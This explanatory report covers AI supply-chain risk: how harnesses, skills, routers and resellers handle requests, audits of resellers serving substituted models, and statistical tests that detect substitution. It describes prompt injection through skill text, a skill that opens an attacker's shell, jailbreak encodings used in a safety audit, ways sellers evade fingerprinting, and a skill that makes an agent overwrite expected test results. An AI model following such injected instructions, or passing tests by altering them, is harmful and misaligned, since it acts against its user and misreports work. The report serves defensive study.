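# Model provenance and supply-chain risk in AI systems

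## The parts of an AI system and whom each one trusts

Model provenance is the verifiable record of who made an AI model, what they made it from, and how it changed before it reached the user. The record matters because almost nobody who uses an AI system built all of it. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers, a third writes the program that turns the model's answers into actions, and strangers write add-ons for that program. Software developers call this a supply chain, where a product depends on outside parts and a fault or an attack in one part can affect everyone who relies on it.

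The central part of an AI system is the model, which consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. A stored copy of the weights is a checkpoint. Developers make many models from an existing one, the base model, by fine-tuning it (training it further), merging it with others, compressing it, or distilling it (training a new model on its answers). The weights produce answers only when a provider runs them at an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns answers. A service has provenance integrity if the model running at its endpoint is the one named in the provider's offer.

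A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through the harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its commands, keeps its memory and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

### One request through a coding agent

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent and types "fix this failing test". OpenAI's Codex CLI is a convenient example because OpenAI publishes its code, and Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes its inner loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

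OpenAI's harness first assembles a request that combines the developer's sentence with standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on which folders commands may write to, further instructions from several places on the machine, and the current folder. The harness runs under the developer's account, so it can read and change roughly what the developer can. OpenAI can also change the harness's behaviour remotely. When Bolin wrote in January 2026, the standing instructions came packaged with the program. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found, Codex was refreshing them from an OpenAI server while it ran, so a developer who never updates the program can still get new instructions.

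A skill may add its own text here. A skill is a folder of written instructions, with optional scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anyone can publish one on a registry, a public site for finding and installing such parts. Installing a skill can be as simple as copying the folder into a directory such as .claude/skills/ (*@skills*, 2026). The skill's author never sees the developer's files directly, but can write instructions that lead the model to read them and can supply scripts that do so. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges with little confirmation. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes an experimental field in which the author lists tools that the skill may use without asking. A harness that confines commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment, limits what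 a skill can do, so the exposure varies from one harness to the next.

Codex then sends the request from the machine to an address in the user's settings, which can belong to OpenAI or to anyone else whose server implements the same interface. Some developers enter the address of a router, an intermediary that receives an agent's requests and forwards them to one or more model providers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the attractions as lower prices, easier payment, and access to models that are unavailable in the user's region. Encryption protects each connection separately, so the router decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the provider. Its operator can therefore read the source code in the prompt, alter the instructions, pick a different model and edit the answer. The user sees the answer and the invoice, but usually cannot see what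 the router sent to the provider. If the request passes through several routers, the user cannot tell from a bad answer which one caused the problem.

At the endpoint, the provider's server assembles the pieces into a final prompt, including a system message that the provider controls, and runs the weights on it. The provider can read all of this and decides which checkpoint to load. Often the provider also trained the model, but any company can run weights that a developer has released openly. In that case, the people who trained the model read none of the prompt, and their influence comes through whatever training put into the weights.

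The harness receives either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that it carries out, such as running the test suite. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing routers, points out that a tool call the agent executes therefore carries the developer's authority. Codex's sandbox covers its built-in shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. Bolin writes that those servers are responsible for their own guardrails and can change their list of tools during a conversation.

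The harness appends the command's output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps each request self-contained, so each one carries the conversation so far, or a shortened version once the history gets long. A router along the way therefore receives the same file contents many times.

To trust a part of an AI system is to act on what it delivers without being able to check it. The developer relies on every part. The harness trusts the route to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that an agent cannot tell from the outside whether a response is exactly what the provider sent or a substitute. The model's answer depends on a prompt that mixes the developer's words with text from skills, files and tools. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in that material to make the model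 act for someone other than its user. Providers may also be misled about which harness is calling them. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, an open-source harness, can present itself to Anthropic's service as Claude Code in order to use a consumer subscription, matching even the opening words of the system prompt and the capitalisation of tool names.

### Four attacks from the world of software packages

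Programmers have relied on a similar chain for years. They build software with packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers have developed a small set of techniques to exploit this reliance.

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a lookalike name, such as "reqeusts", and waits for someone who meant to install "requests". Dependency confusion exploits a name shared by a private package and a public one. A firm might keep an internal package called "acme-billing" on its own server. An outsider publishes another "acme-billing" on the public registry with a higher version number, and a build tool that searches both places installs the outsider's copy because it looks newer. In an account takeover, the attacker steals a maintainer's password and releases a malicious version under the maintainer's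 name. A malicious update can also happen without theft, for instance when a tired maintainer hands a popular package to a volunteer who then slips harmful code into the next release. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version identified by a cryptographic hash, protects a project from the bad release until someone updates the pin.

*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao et al., 2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found copies of two known malicious ones, "clawhub1" and "clawbhub", in an unrelated repository. Both names resemble ClawHub, a skill marketplace. Skills are easier to confuse with one another than packages ever were, since 58.73% share a name with at least one other skill, and nearly all of those namesakes differ in content. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* attributes this to the lack of namespaces, the prefixes that tie a name to its owner.

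Ordinary package attacks also reach AI systems unchanged, because skills depend on packages. Jia and colleagues traced packages including axios, which was the target of a documented supply-chain attack. They found that 98.01% of the dependencies on axios were indirect, coming through another component, so a reviewer who reads only the skill would miss them.

### A package beside a model, a skill and a harness

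| | Software package | Model | Skill | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user installs | Code, plus the packages it depends on | A checkpoint, or nothing if the model sits behind an endpoint | A folder of prose instructions and optional scripts | A program, plus the packages it depends on |
| Can a person read it before use? | Yes, where the source is available | No; a person can only test its answers | Yes, except for hidden characters and anything it fetches later | Partly; some are open source, and some instructions arrive from a server |
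| When it acts | At installation, if it has an install script, and whenever a program calls it | At every request | When a task matches its description | Throughout the session |
| With whose permissions | Those of the user who installs or runs it | None of its own; the harness runs its tool calls | The user's, within the harness's limits | The user's |
| How it changes | A new version from the registry | A new checkpoint, or a change at the endpoint that the user may not notice | A fresh copy, or an update through a plug-in marketplace | A new release, or new instructions from its maker |

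Only 20.12% of the skills in Jia and colleagues' collection state a version, and a copied skill tends to lose the link to the repository it came from. A stale copy won't receive malicious updates, but it won't receive security fixes either. If a skill's instructions point to a web page, its behaviour can also change without an update whenever the page's owner edits the page. Plug-ins, which can bundle skills with other extensions, behave more like packages. Red Hat (2026) warns that a compromise anywhere in a plug-in's publishing pipeline reaches every machine that installs or updates the plug-in. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that applications depend on MCP servers much as they depend on packages, but without a package manager to handle declaration, version resolution or trust.

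Scripts inside skills can carry the same malicious code as ordinary software packages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares a malicious PyPI package with a skill called "math-calculator". Apart from the server address, both contain the same few lines of code, which connect to an attacker's server and give the attacker a command prompt on the victim's machine. The package runs this code during installation, while the skill runs it when an agent uses the skill. A reviewer who knows what to look for can find the code in either place.

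A reviewer cannot read a model's weights line by line. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and each answer depends on enormous numbers of them together, so no reviewer can point to the entry that makes the model misstate a date or write insecure code when a certain word appears. Researchers have linked some internal patterns to particular behaviours, but they are far from being able to read a whole model. Some checkpoint file formats can also carry code that runs on loading, but that code is separate from the weights, and a scanner can look for it. To check the weights themselves, buyers can only ask the model questions and judge its answers, which tells them little about how it would respond to questions they did not ask.

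Skills, by contrast, are written in text that anyone can read, and the text itself can carry the attack. Guo and colleagues describe a skill named "google-workspace" whose "Prerequisites" section tells the agent to download a program from an outside address and run it. The instruction looks like normal setup advice, and an agent that follows it runs the attacker's program. The skill itself needs no malicious code, so a scanner that searches packages for suspicious code finds only English instructions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) observes that the tool descriptions of MCP servers are also prose that affects what an agent plans to do, so these servers share the weakness. Red Hat calls prompt injection through skill files the most dangerous surface of a plug-in and says that it has no automated defence. The claim about defences is slightly too strong, since Anthropic now has Claude review skills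 that its business customers upload, but no scan can determine by pattern alone whether a request to install something is honest.

### Mislabelled, defective or malicious

A part may not be what its label says. The clearest case is model substitution, in which a service runs a different or altered model under the advertised name. Wu and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 routers and compared the answers with those from the official services. In the first round, nine routers gave measurably different answers for at least one model. They caution that changed instructions, different settings or stored answers could each cause such a difference, so the test does not establish which model a router used.

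A part can also be authentic and still be defective or slanted. The genuine checkpoint of a well-known model can produce false statements or favour one side of a political question. A skill for repairing tests might tell the agent to overwrite the expected result whenever a test fails, so that the test passes but the bug remains, even though nobody meant any harm. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the company's scan looks for skills built to misuse their access and will not catch one that merely behaves in ways the user did not intend.

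Some parts, such as "math-calculator", are built to do harm. Intent separates these from merely defective parts, but it is hard to observe. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious only if it behaves harmfully and its construction points to deliberate abuse. They criticise an earlier scan, which flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, because it could not distinguish attackers from careless developers.

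The categories overlap. A typosquatted package, for example, is both mislabelled and malicious. They are still worth separating because each calls for a different check. Comparing a file's hash with the publisher's can expose a swapped checkpoint, but it will not detect a biased model, or a poisoned release from a hijacked account if the attacker also published the matching hash.

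## When an API serves a different model from the one named

Programs send requests to an endpoint through an API, and each request specifies a model by name. A seller can run a cheaper model and still put the requested name in the reply, and users can rarely detect the substitution from a single answer.

### Why sellers substitute, and what they serve instead

The most obvious motive is to save money. At 16 bits per weight, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, while the version with 70 billion needs about 140. A seller who charges for the larger version but runs the smaller one therefore needs far fewer chips. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more innocent motive. When too many requests arrive for one model, a provider may send some of them to another that has spare capacity. In both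 cases, if the provider doesn't disclose the switch, the buyer unknowingly gets a different model from the one named.

Regional restrictions create a market in which swaps are hard to police. OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic bars sales to regions it does not support, so some researchers in those places buy from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. A shadow API independently resells access to proprietary models without documenting where it gets the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid reselling access, so a cheated customer can hardly ask OpenAI for help. A reseller that loses its account with its supplier must also either substitute another model or stop service.

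The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama sold as the 70-billion one. It may be a quantized copy of the named model, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost, so its outputs differ slightly. Some sellers could use a model from another family or a fine-tuned variant of the named one. With reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a seller can also save money by serving a version that skips this reasoning.

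A seller can also divert only some of the requests to a substitute. If a share p still goes to the named model, the buyer's average accuracy is p times the named model's accuracy plus (1 − p) times the substitute's. For example, if the named model gets 90% of a buyer's questions right and the substitute gets 50%, diverting one request in five lowers the average to 82%. The buyer could easily blame that drop on a harder batch of questions. Cai and colleagues add that a seller could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. They set up these schemes as scenarios for testing detection methods and did not establish how many sellers use them.

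### An audit of 24 endpoints

Zhang and colleagues searched for shadow APIs in the public code of 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that called the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new address. In total, they found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

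The team audited three of the services, which it calls A, E and H, between September and December 2025. It chose them because they were popular and all sold the same eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, which gave it 24 endpoints to test. Service E draws on more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labels some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded. The team bought only endpoints that E labelled as official, so its results for E cover only the better part of what E sells.

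The team identified the models by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models and finds the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more (12.50%) matched the right model, but their answers differed from the reference answers much more than the official API's did.

| Model sold | Reseller | Closest match | What the match would mean |
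|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger sibling |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open-weight model from another family |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Small open-weight model from another family |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger sibling |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash | Newer version |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Older version |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Small open-weight model from another family |
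| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Version without reasoning |

Four of the eleven mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the customer paid for, which is odd if the aim was to save money. OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini, and H sold GPT-5-mini at only 9% above the official price. H may have had a cheap source of GPT-5, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

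The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is doubtful too. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, the two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues concede that this gap is much smaller than one would expect between a frontier model and one with 9 billion weights. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but their other suspected substitute did worse on AIME than on any other test. It seems more likely that the resellers ran some stronger model that the fingerprint library lacked, or diverted only part of the traffic.

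The case of GPT-4o-mini at reseller H is firmer, because the fingerprint and the scores both point to a substitution. The endpoint's closest match was Qwen2.5-7B, and its mathematics score fell sharply. The team then ran Qwen2.5-7B itself, which scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini. That is a difference of about three questions in 198. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, it scored 3.33% against 14.44%. The reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI, and a buyer who checked the endpoint with GPQA alone would have found nothing wrong.

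Paying more does not seem to make a buyer more likely to get the named model. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, and the endpoint still matched a different model. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across the endpoints they tested. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. That claim is too strong for a sample of 24 endpoints from three resellers, but a high price does not guarantee that a buyer gets the named model.

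### The right fingerprint and the wrong answers

The largest drop in accuracy in the audit occurred at endpoints that passed the identity check. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but averaged 36.95% through the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, it lost between 40 and 43 points. Gemini-2.5-flash was still the closest match at all three resellers. The match at reseller A was loose enough to count among the three strong deviations, but the match at reseller E was nearly as close as the one at Google's own API.

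One question concerns a woman in active labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The correct answer is to treat her and transfer her after a written request, and Google's API returned it in all three runs. All three resellers returned the same wrong answer every time, which was to transfer her only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

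Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. That may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without extended reasoning, got 932 of the same 1,273 questions right (about 73%) through its official API, so losing reasoning alone should not lower a capable model's score to 37%. The researchers also mention wrong settings, a shortened context and hidden changes to the prompt, any of which could damage the answers without changing the fingerprint. A shared upstream supplier would explain why the three resellers had almost identical scores, but the team found no evidence of one.

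In a second example, reseller A's Gemini-2.5-pro was the same distance from the reference answers as Google's API, to two decimal places, but scored 40 points lower on AIME 2025. A matching fingerprint is therefore some evidence of which weights are running, but very little evidence of how well they perform. Zhang and colleagues combined fingerprints with checks of accuracy, response times and the overall distribution of answers. Only four of the 24 endpoints passed all four checks, and three of those were at E.

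### Safety scores and published research

The team also sent the endpoints harmful requests, disguised with four known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Another model then rated how harmful each answer was, with higher scores meaning a less safe endpoint. The resellers scored higher than the official endpoints in some tests and lower in others. When the team encoded its requests in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at reseller A and 0.02 at OpenAI. With FlipAttack, which reverses the characters of a request, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 0.67 at the resellers and 0.90 at Google.

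The first difference is a doubling of a very small number. The second is far larger, but the resellers' endpoints may have been worse at following the disguised request rather than more cautious. A model has to decode reversed text before it can answer it, and the same endpoints were failing at medical and legal questions.

A reseller's model may resist an attack better or worse than the model it is sold as, and either difference can mislead a safety researcher. Someone who tested FlipAttack through a reseller would overestimate Gemini-2.5-flash's resistance to it, and people relying on Google's API would underestimate their risk. Someone who tested the Base64 attack on GPT-5-mini through A might report a success rate that nobody could reproduce through OpenAI. Research outside safety can be misled too, since a paper that compares two models through resellers may be comparing two other models.

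Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers have wrong results. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of them, and they withheld the titles because the authors had no reason at the time to suspect the endpoints. An audit in late 2025 can't establish what a reseller served in 2024, especially if the reseller has since closed. The team has been writing to the authors. It asks researchers to publish the endpoint's address, the model version and the date of access, and to keep the raw responses for others to examine.

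The audit covers three services and provides no evidence about the models behind the other 14. Fingerprints are probabilistic, and even a correct one does not establish intent, because the reseller's own supplier may have swapped the model. The models in the audit are no longer the newest, though Wu and colleagues' router test found unexplained differences with current ones too.

### One open-weight model, many hosts

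Buyers can run into similar trouble with reputable companies that host the same openly released model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 providers in late 2025 and found 23 that offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Listed prices tended to be close to the developer's, but speed, error handling and maximum input length varied much more. The team works for AI Ping, which routes customers' requests between such hosts and so benefits if the hosts differ. The researchers did not compare the quality of the answers.

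In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by running the AIME 2025 benchmark 32 times on each host. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

The low scores had different causes. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, open-source software for serving models, which ignored the customer's setting for how long the model should reason. Every request ran at medium effort, even when the customer had chosen high. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. CompactifAI advertises highly compressed versions of open models, so its customers had some warning, although the company also claimed that compression preserved the original accuracy.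 Amazon's score was still only 80.0% in the second round.

*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 endpoints serving the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and still finds that their scores differ by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 points on a broader measure of quality.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a better idea of what goes wrong day to day. Epoch ran several open models through different hosts and concluded that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in their scores. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some imposed a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. When Epoch reached gpt-oss-120b on Amazon through OpenRouter, a routing service, the reasoning setting didn't get through, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the more established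 Qwen3. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so its scores don't separate unreliable service from poor answers, though both affect customers.

Tool calls are especially fragile, because the software has to format the conversation exactly as it was formatted in the model's training. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a standard vLLM installation. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's copy produced 218. The main fault was that vLLM left out a marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued with plain text instead of calling a tool. Correcting the formatting raised the number of valid calls to roughly 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, many because the model tried to use tools that the request had not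 offered. Moonshot's API includes a component that blocks such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. A customer using the installation before these corrections would have had good reason to suspect that it was serving a different model, even though it was running Kimi K2.

Quantization is harder to classify. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantized copy as a substitution, and it is one if the buyer was promised full precision, but many offers don't mention precision. According to *compar:IA* (2026), some hosts used by the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notably those it reaches through OpenRouter, may serve copies at 8 bits or fewer without disclosing it, which makes the site's comparisons between models less reliable. Low precision is not suspicious in itself, however. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the official release of that model already uses 4-bit weights,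 so a host running it at 4 bits is serving what Moonshot published.

Developers have begun to check the hosts that serve their models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* introduced a public test of tool calls, citing Kimi K2's inconsistent performance across vendors. The company released a wider set of tests with K2.6, and *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the gap between its own API and other hosts as widespread. Moonshot competes with those hosts to sell access to its models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the faults that Epoch and the vLLM engineer found support it. Moonshot traced a significant share of the odd scores to customers or hosts using the wrong settings for how the model picks each word. Its new tests include AIME 2025 because long answers expose memory bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss.

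## How a buyer can test which model is answering

A single answer rarely exposes a substitution, because a model picks each word partly at random and so gives different answers to the same prompt. Two models also often give the same answer. The buyer therefore has to collect many answers and work out whether the advertised model could plausibly have written them all.

Cai and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the endpoint does. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the provider is honest:

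P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x.

The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least some prompts. A false positive occurs when the test flags an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and a false negative occurs when it misses a substitution. The test's power is the share of substitutions it detects.

A seller who sends a share p of requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one produces a mixture:

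P_mixed = p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt.

Subtracting P_spec from both sides leaves (1 − p)(P_alt − P_spec), the gap between what the buyer gets and what the buyer paid for. If the seller diverts one request in ten, the gap is a tenth of what a full swap would produce, while the random variation between answers stays about the same. A test that compares averages then needs roughly a hundred times as many answers as it would for a full swap, because the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A test that looks for individual answers the advertised model would almost never write needs only about ten times as many as it would for a full swap.

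### Names and writing style

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Many models will give their family and developer, but little else. When Cai and colleagues asked about size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. A seller can also put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the hidden instructions, and models from other families will usually then identify themselves as LLaMA. An endpoint that serves the advertised model can also fail this test. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

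Writing habits are harder to fake. A text classifier can learn them from labelled samples of several models' output, then identify which of those models wrote a new text. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller members of one family about 80% of the time. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell four open models from their quantized copies, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Every classifier scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

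That failure matters more because quantized copies sometimes perform worse than the originals. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3-8B scored 15.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 20.4% for the original. The 8-bit copy of the larger Llama-3-70B, however, came within half a point of the original on a general-knowledge exam.

A seller can also confuse a classifier by switching models partway through a conversation. Because each request carries the whole conversation, the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, a reseller who sent only the first four turns to the advertised model would save 52% to 61% of the bill. The cheaper model then receives four turns of the advertised model's prose and starts to imitate it. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, the classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. The detection rate for Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, fell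 from 87% to 54%. Retraining the classifier on such handoffs raised detection of DeepSeek to 83% but of Haiku only to 62%, and it did not improve detection of a model missing from the training data.

### Questions that give a model away

LLMmap, the active fingerprinting tool used in the reseller audit, turns an endpoint's answers into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for known models. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking at least 24 questions. They treat an endpoint as suspect if the nearest match is a different model, or if the distance is more than 1.25 times that of the official service. The tool can identify only models in its library, so it will match an unlisted substitute to a different model.

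Other fingerprints work because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of Tian's trials when asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from five multiple-choice questions of this sort. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, but only for sellers who swap the model on every request.

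In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also estimate the share of requests that a seller diverts to another model. They measure how often the advertised model gives an untypical answer (a) and how often a known substitute does (q). If a fraction f of the endpoint's answers are untypical, the estimated share is (f − a)/(q − a). For example, if a is 2%, q is 52% and f is 17%, the seller is diverting about 30% of requests. When the true share was 30%, their test detected the diversion in 85% of cases on average, with 1.7% false positives. These results apply only to pairs of models that the questions separate well enough.

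A seller can learn to recognise fingerprinting questions, such as requests to flip a coin, because few customers ask them, and can then send them to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple classifier that spotted 98% of the questions in several common fingerprinting tests while misclassifying 1% of ordinary requests. Questions from KBF, a test that asks about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, were much harder to detect. The classifier caught none of them before it had seen an example and 40% afterwards.

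Long conversations can make a test wrongly flag an honest seller. After several turns, the digit Gemma gave most often changed from 3 to 7, and a test calibrated on fresh conversations flagged the genuine model every time. The auditor can avoid this by calibrating on similar conversations with the official service.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test needs no library of suspects. The buyer sends the same prompts to the official service and the endpoint, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Model equality testing, the version that Cai and colleagues and the reseller audit both used, relies on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

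MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the official service, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k measures how alike two answers are, which Cai and colleagues do by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose two answers from the same service match at 12 positions on average, whichever service it is, but an official answer and an endpoint answer match at only 9. MMD² is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both services ran the same model in the same way, official and endpoint answers would also match at 12 positions on average, and MMD² would be zero.

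With a limited number of answers, MMD² is never exactly zero, so the buyer needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. A permutation test estimates this by pooling all the answers, shuffling them, splitting them into two new sets of the original sizes and calculating MMD² again. The researchers repeat this 1,000 times. If the endpoint is running the official model, the labels "official" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and the real value should look like any of the shuffled ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffled values match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 0.01, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the test rejects the null.

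This test detects full swaps to a clearly different model much more reliably than subtle swaps. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with 8-bit copies, its power for smaller models stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-positive rate, when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers. The drop follows from the mixture formula, in which MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of answers the copy supplies. At a 20% share, MMD² is 4% of its value under a full swap.

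The test can also be too sensitive for the buyer's purpose. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts of the same open models, and their own test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in precision and low-level software. These rejections are correct under the strict null, since the outputs differ, but they reflect a change in settings rather than a change of model. *CertClaim* (2026) traces the problem to comparing every endpoint with a single reference configuration, which makes an honest provider's change of settings look like a swap.

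### Token probabilities

Some APIs return log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token it wrote. A buyer with a copy of the weights can run the same text through them and compare the results. This gives far more information than the words alone, and Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software method, sensitive enough to detect quantization. But they also found that identical weights produced slightly different log-probabilities on different chips and serving software, so they don't think the method is accurate enough to rely on.

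Many buyers can't use a test that relies on model weights or log-probabilities. Outsiders don't have the weights for GPT or Claude, and in March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock didn't return log-probabilities. Providers that do return them can stop at any time.

A provider that wants to be checked could offer other evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secret statistical watermark in the reasoning summaries that some models show beside their answers. An auditor who holds the key can check whether a summary fits the advertised model. The check covers only the summary, so a provider could still generate the answer with a different model. Hardware attestation would give stronger proof, but it also needs the provider to take part.

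### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

A buyer who has the model's weights doesn't need the provider's log-probabilities, because they can run the returned text through a local copy to see how likely the model was to write it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for partial substitution. The researchers, from TokenRhythm Technologies, use a looser null hypothesis that the endpoint runs the advertised model under some legitimate configuration. A host may legitimately change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, penalise repeated words, or add a default system prompt.

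Such settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution makes a few answers very unusual. For each answer, the test calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²,

where s is how surprising each token was to the advertised model (the negative log of its probability), and H and σ² are the mean and variance that the model itself would predict for that surprise. The test then tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the z scores add up closest to zero, which absorbs most of the shift that all the answers share. Finally, it counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated honest endpoints under 16 to 19 configurations and chose a count that no configuration would exceed more than 5% of the time. For 200 answers, the threshold was between five and eight.

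The team checked for false positives on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models. The highest false-positive rate was 6.9% of audits. The table gives the test's statistical power when a seller diverts 10% of requests and the buyer sends 200.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
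| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model is the hardest substitute to detect. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the test's power to detect the other provider's copy of that release to 62% on short answers and 93% on long ones. The extra requests did not help with long answers from the developer's platform, where power never exceeded 7% even when the seller diverted a quarter of the requests. Both services offered the same release, so whether the test worked apparently depended on how each service ran the model.

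Model equality testing detected none of the main substitutes at 10% on short answers when calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings. Mei and colleagues adapted this rival test themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but the result is consistent with what Cai and colleagues found at 20%.

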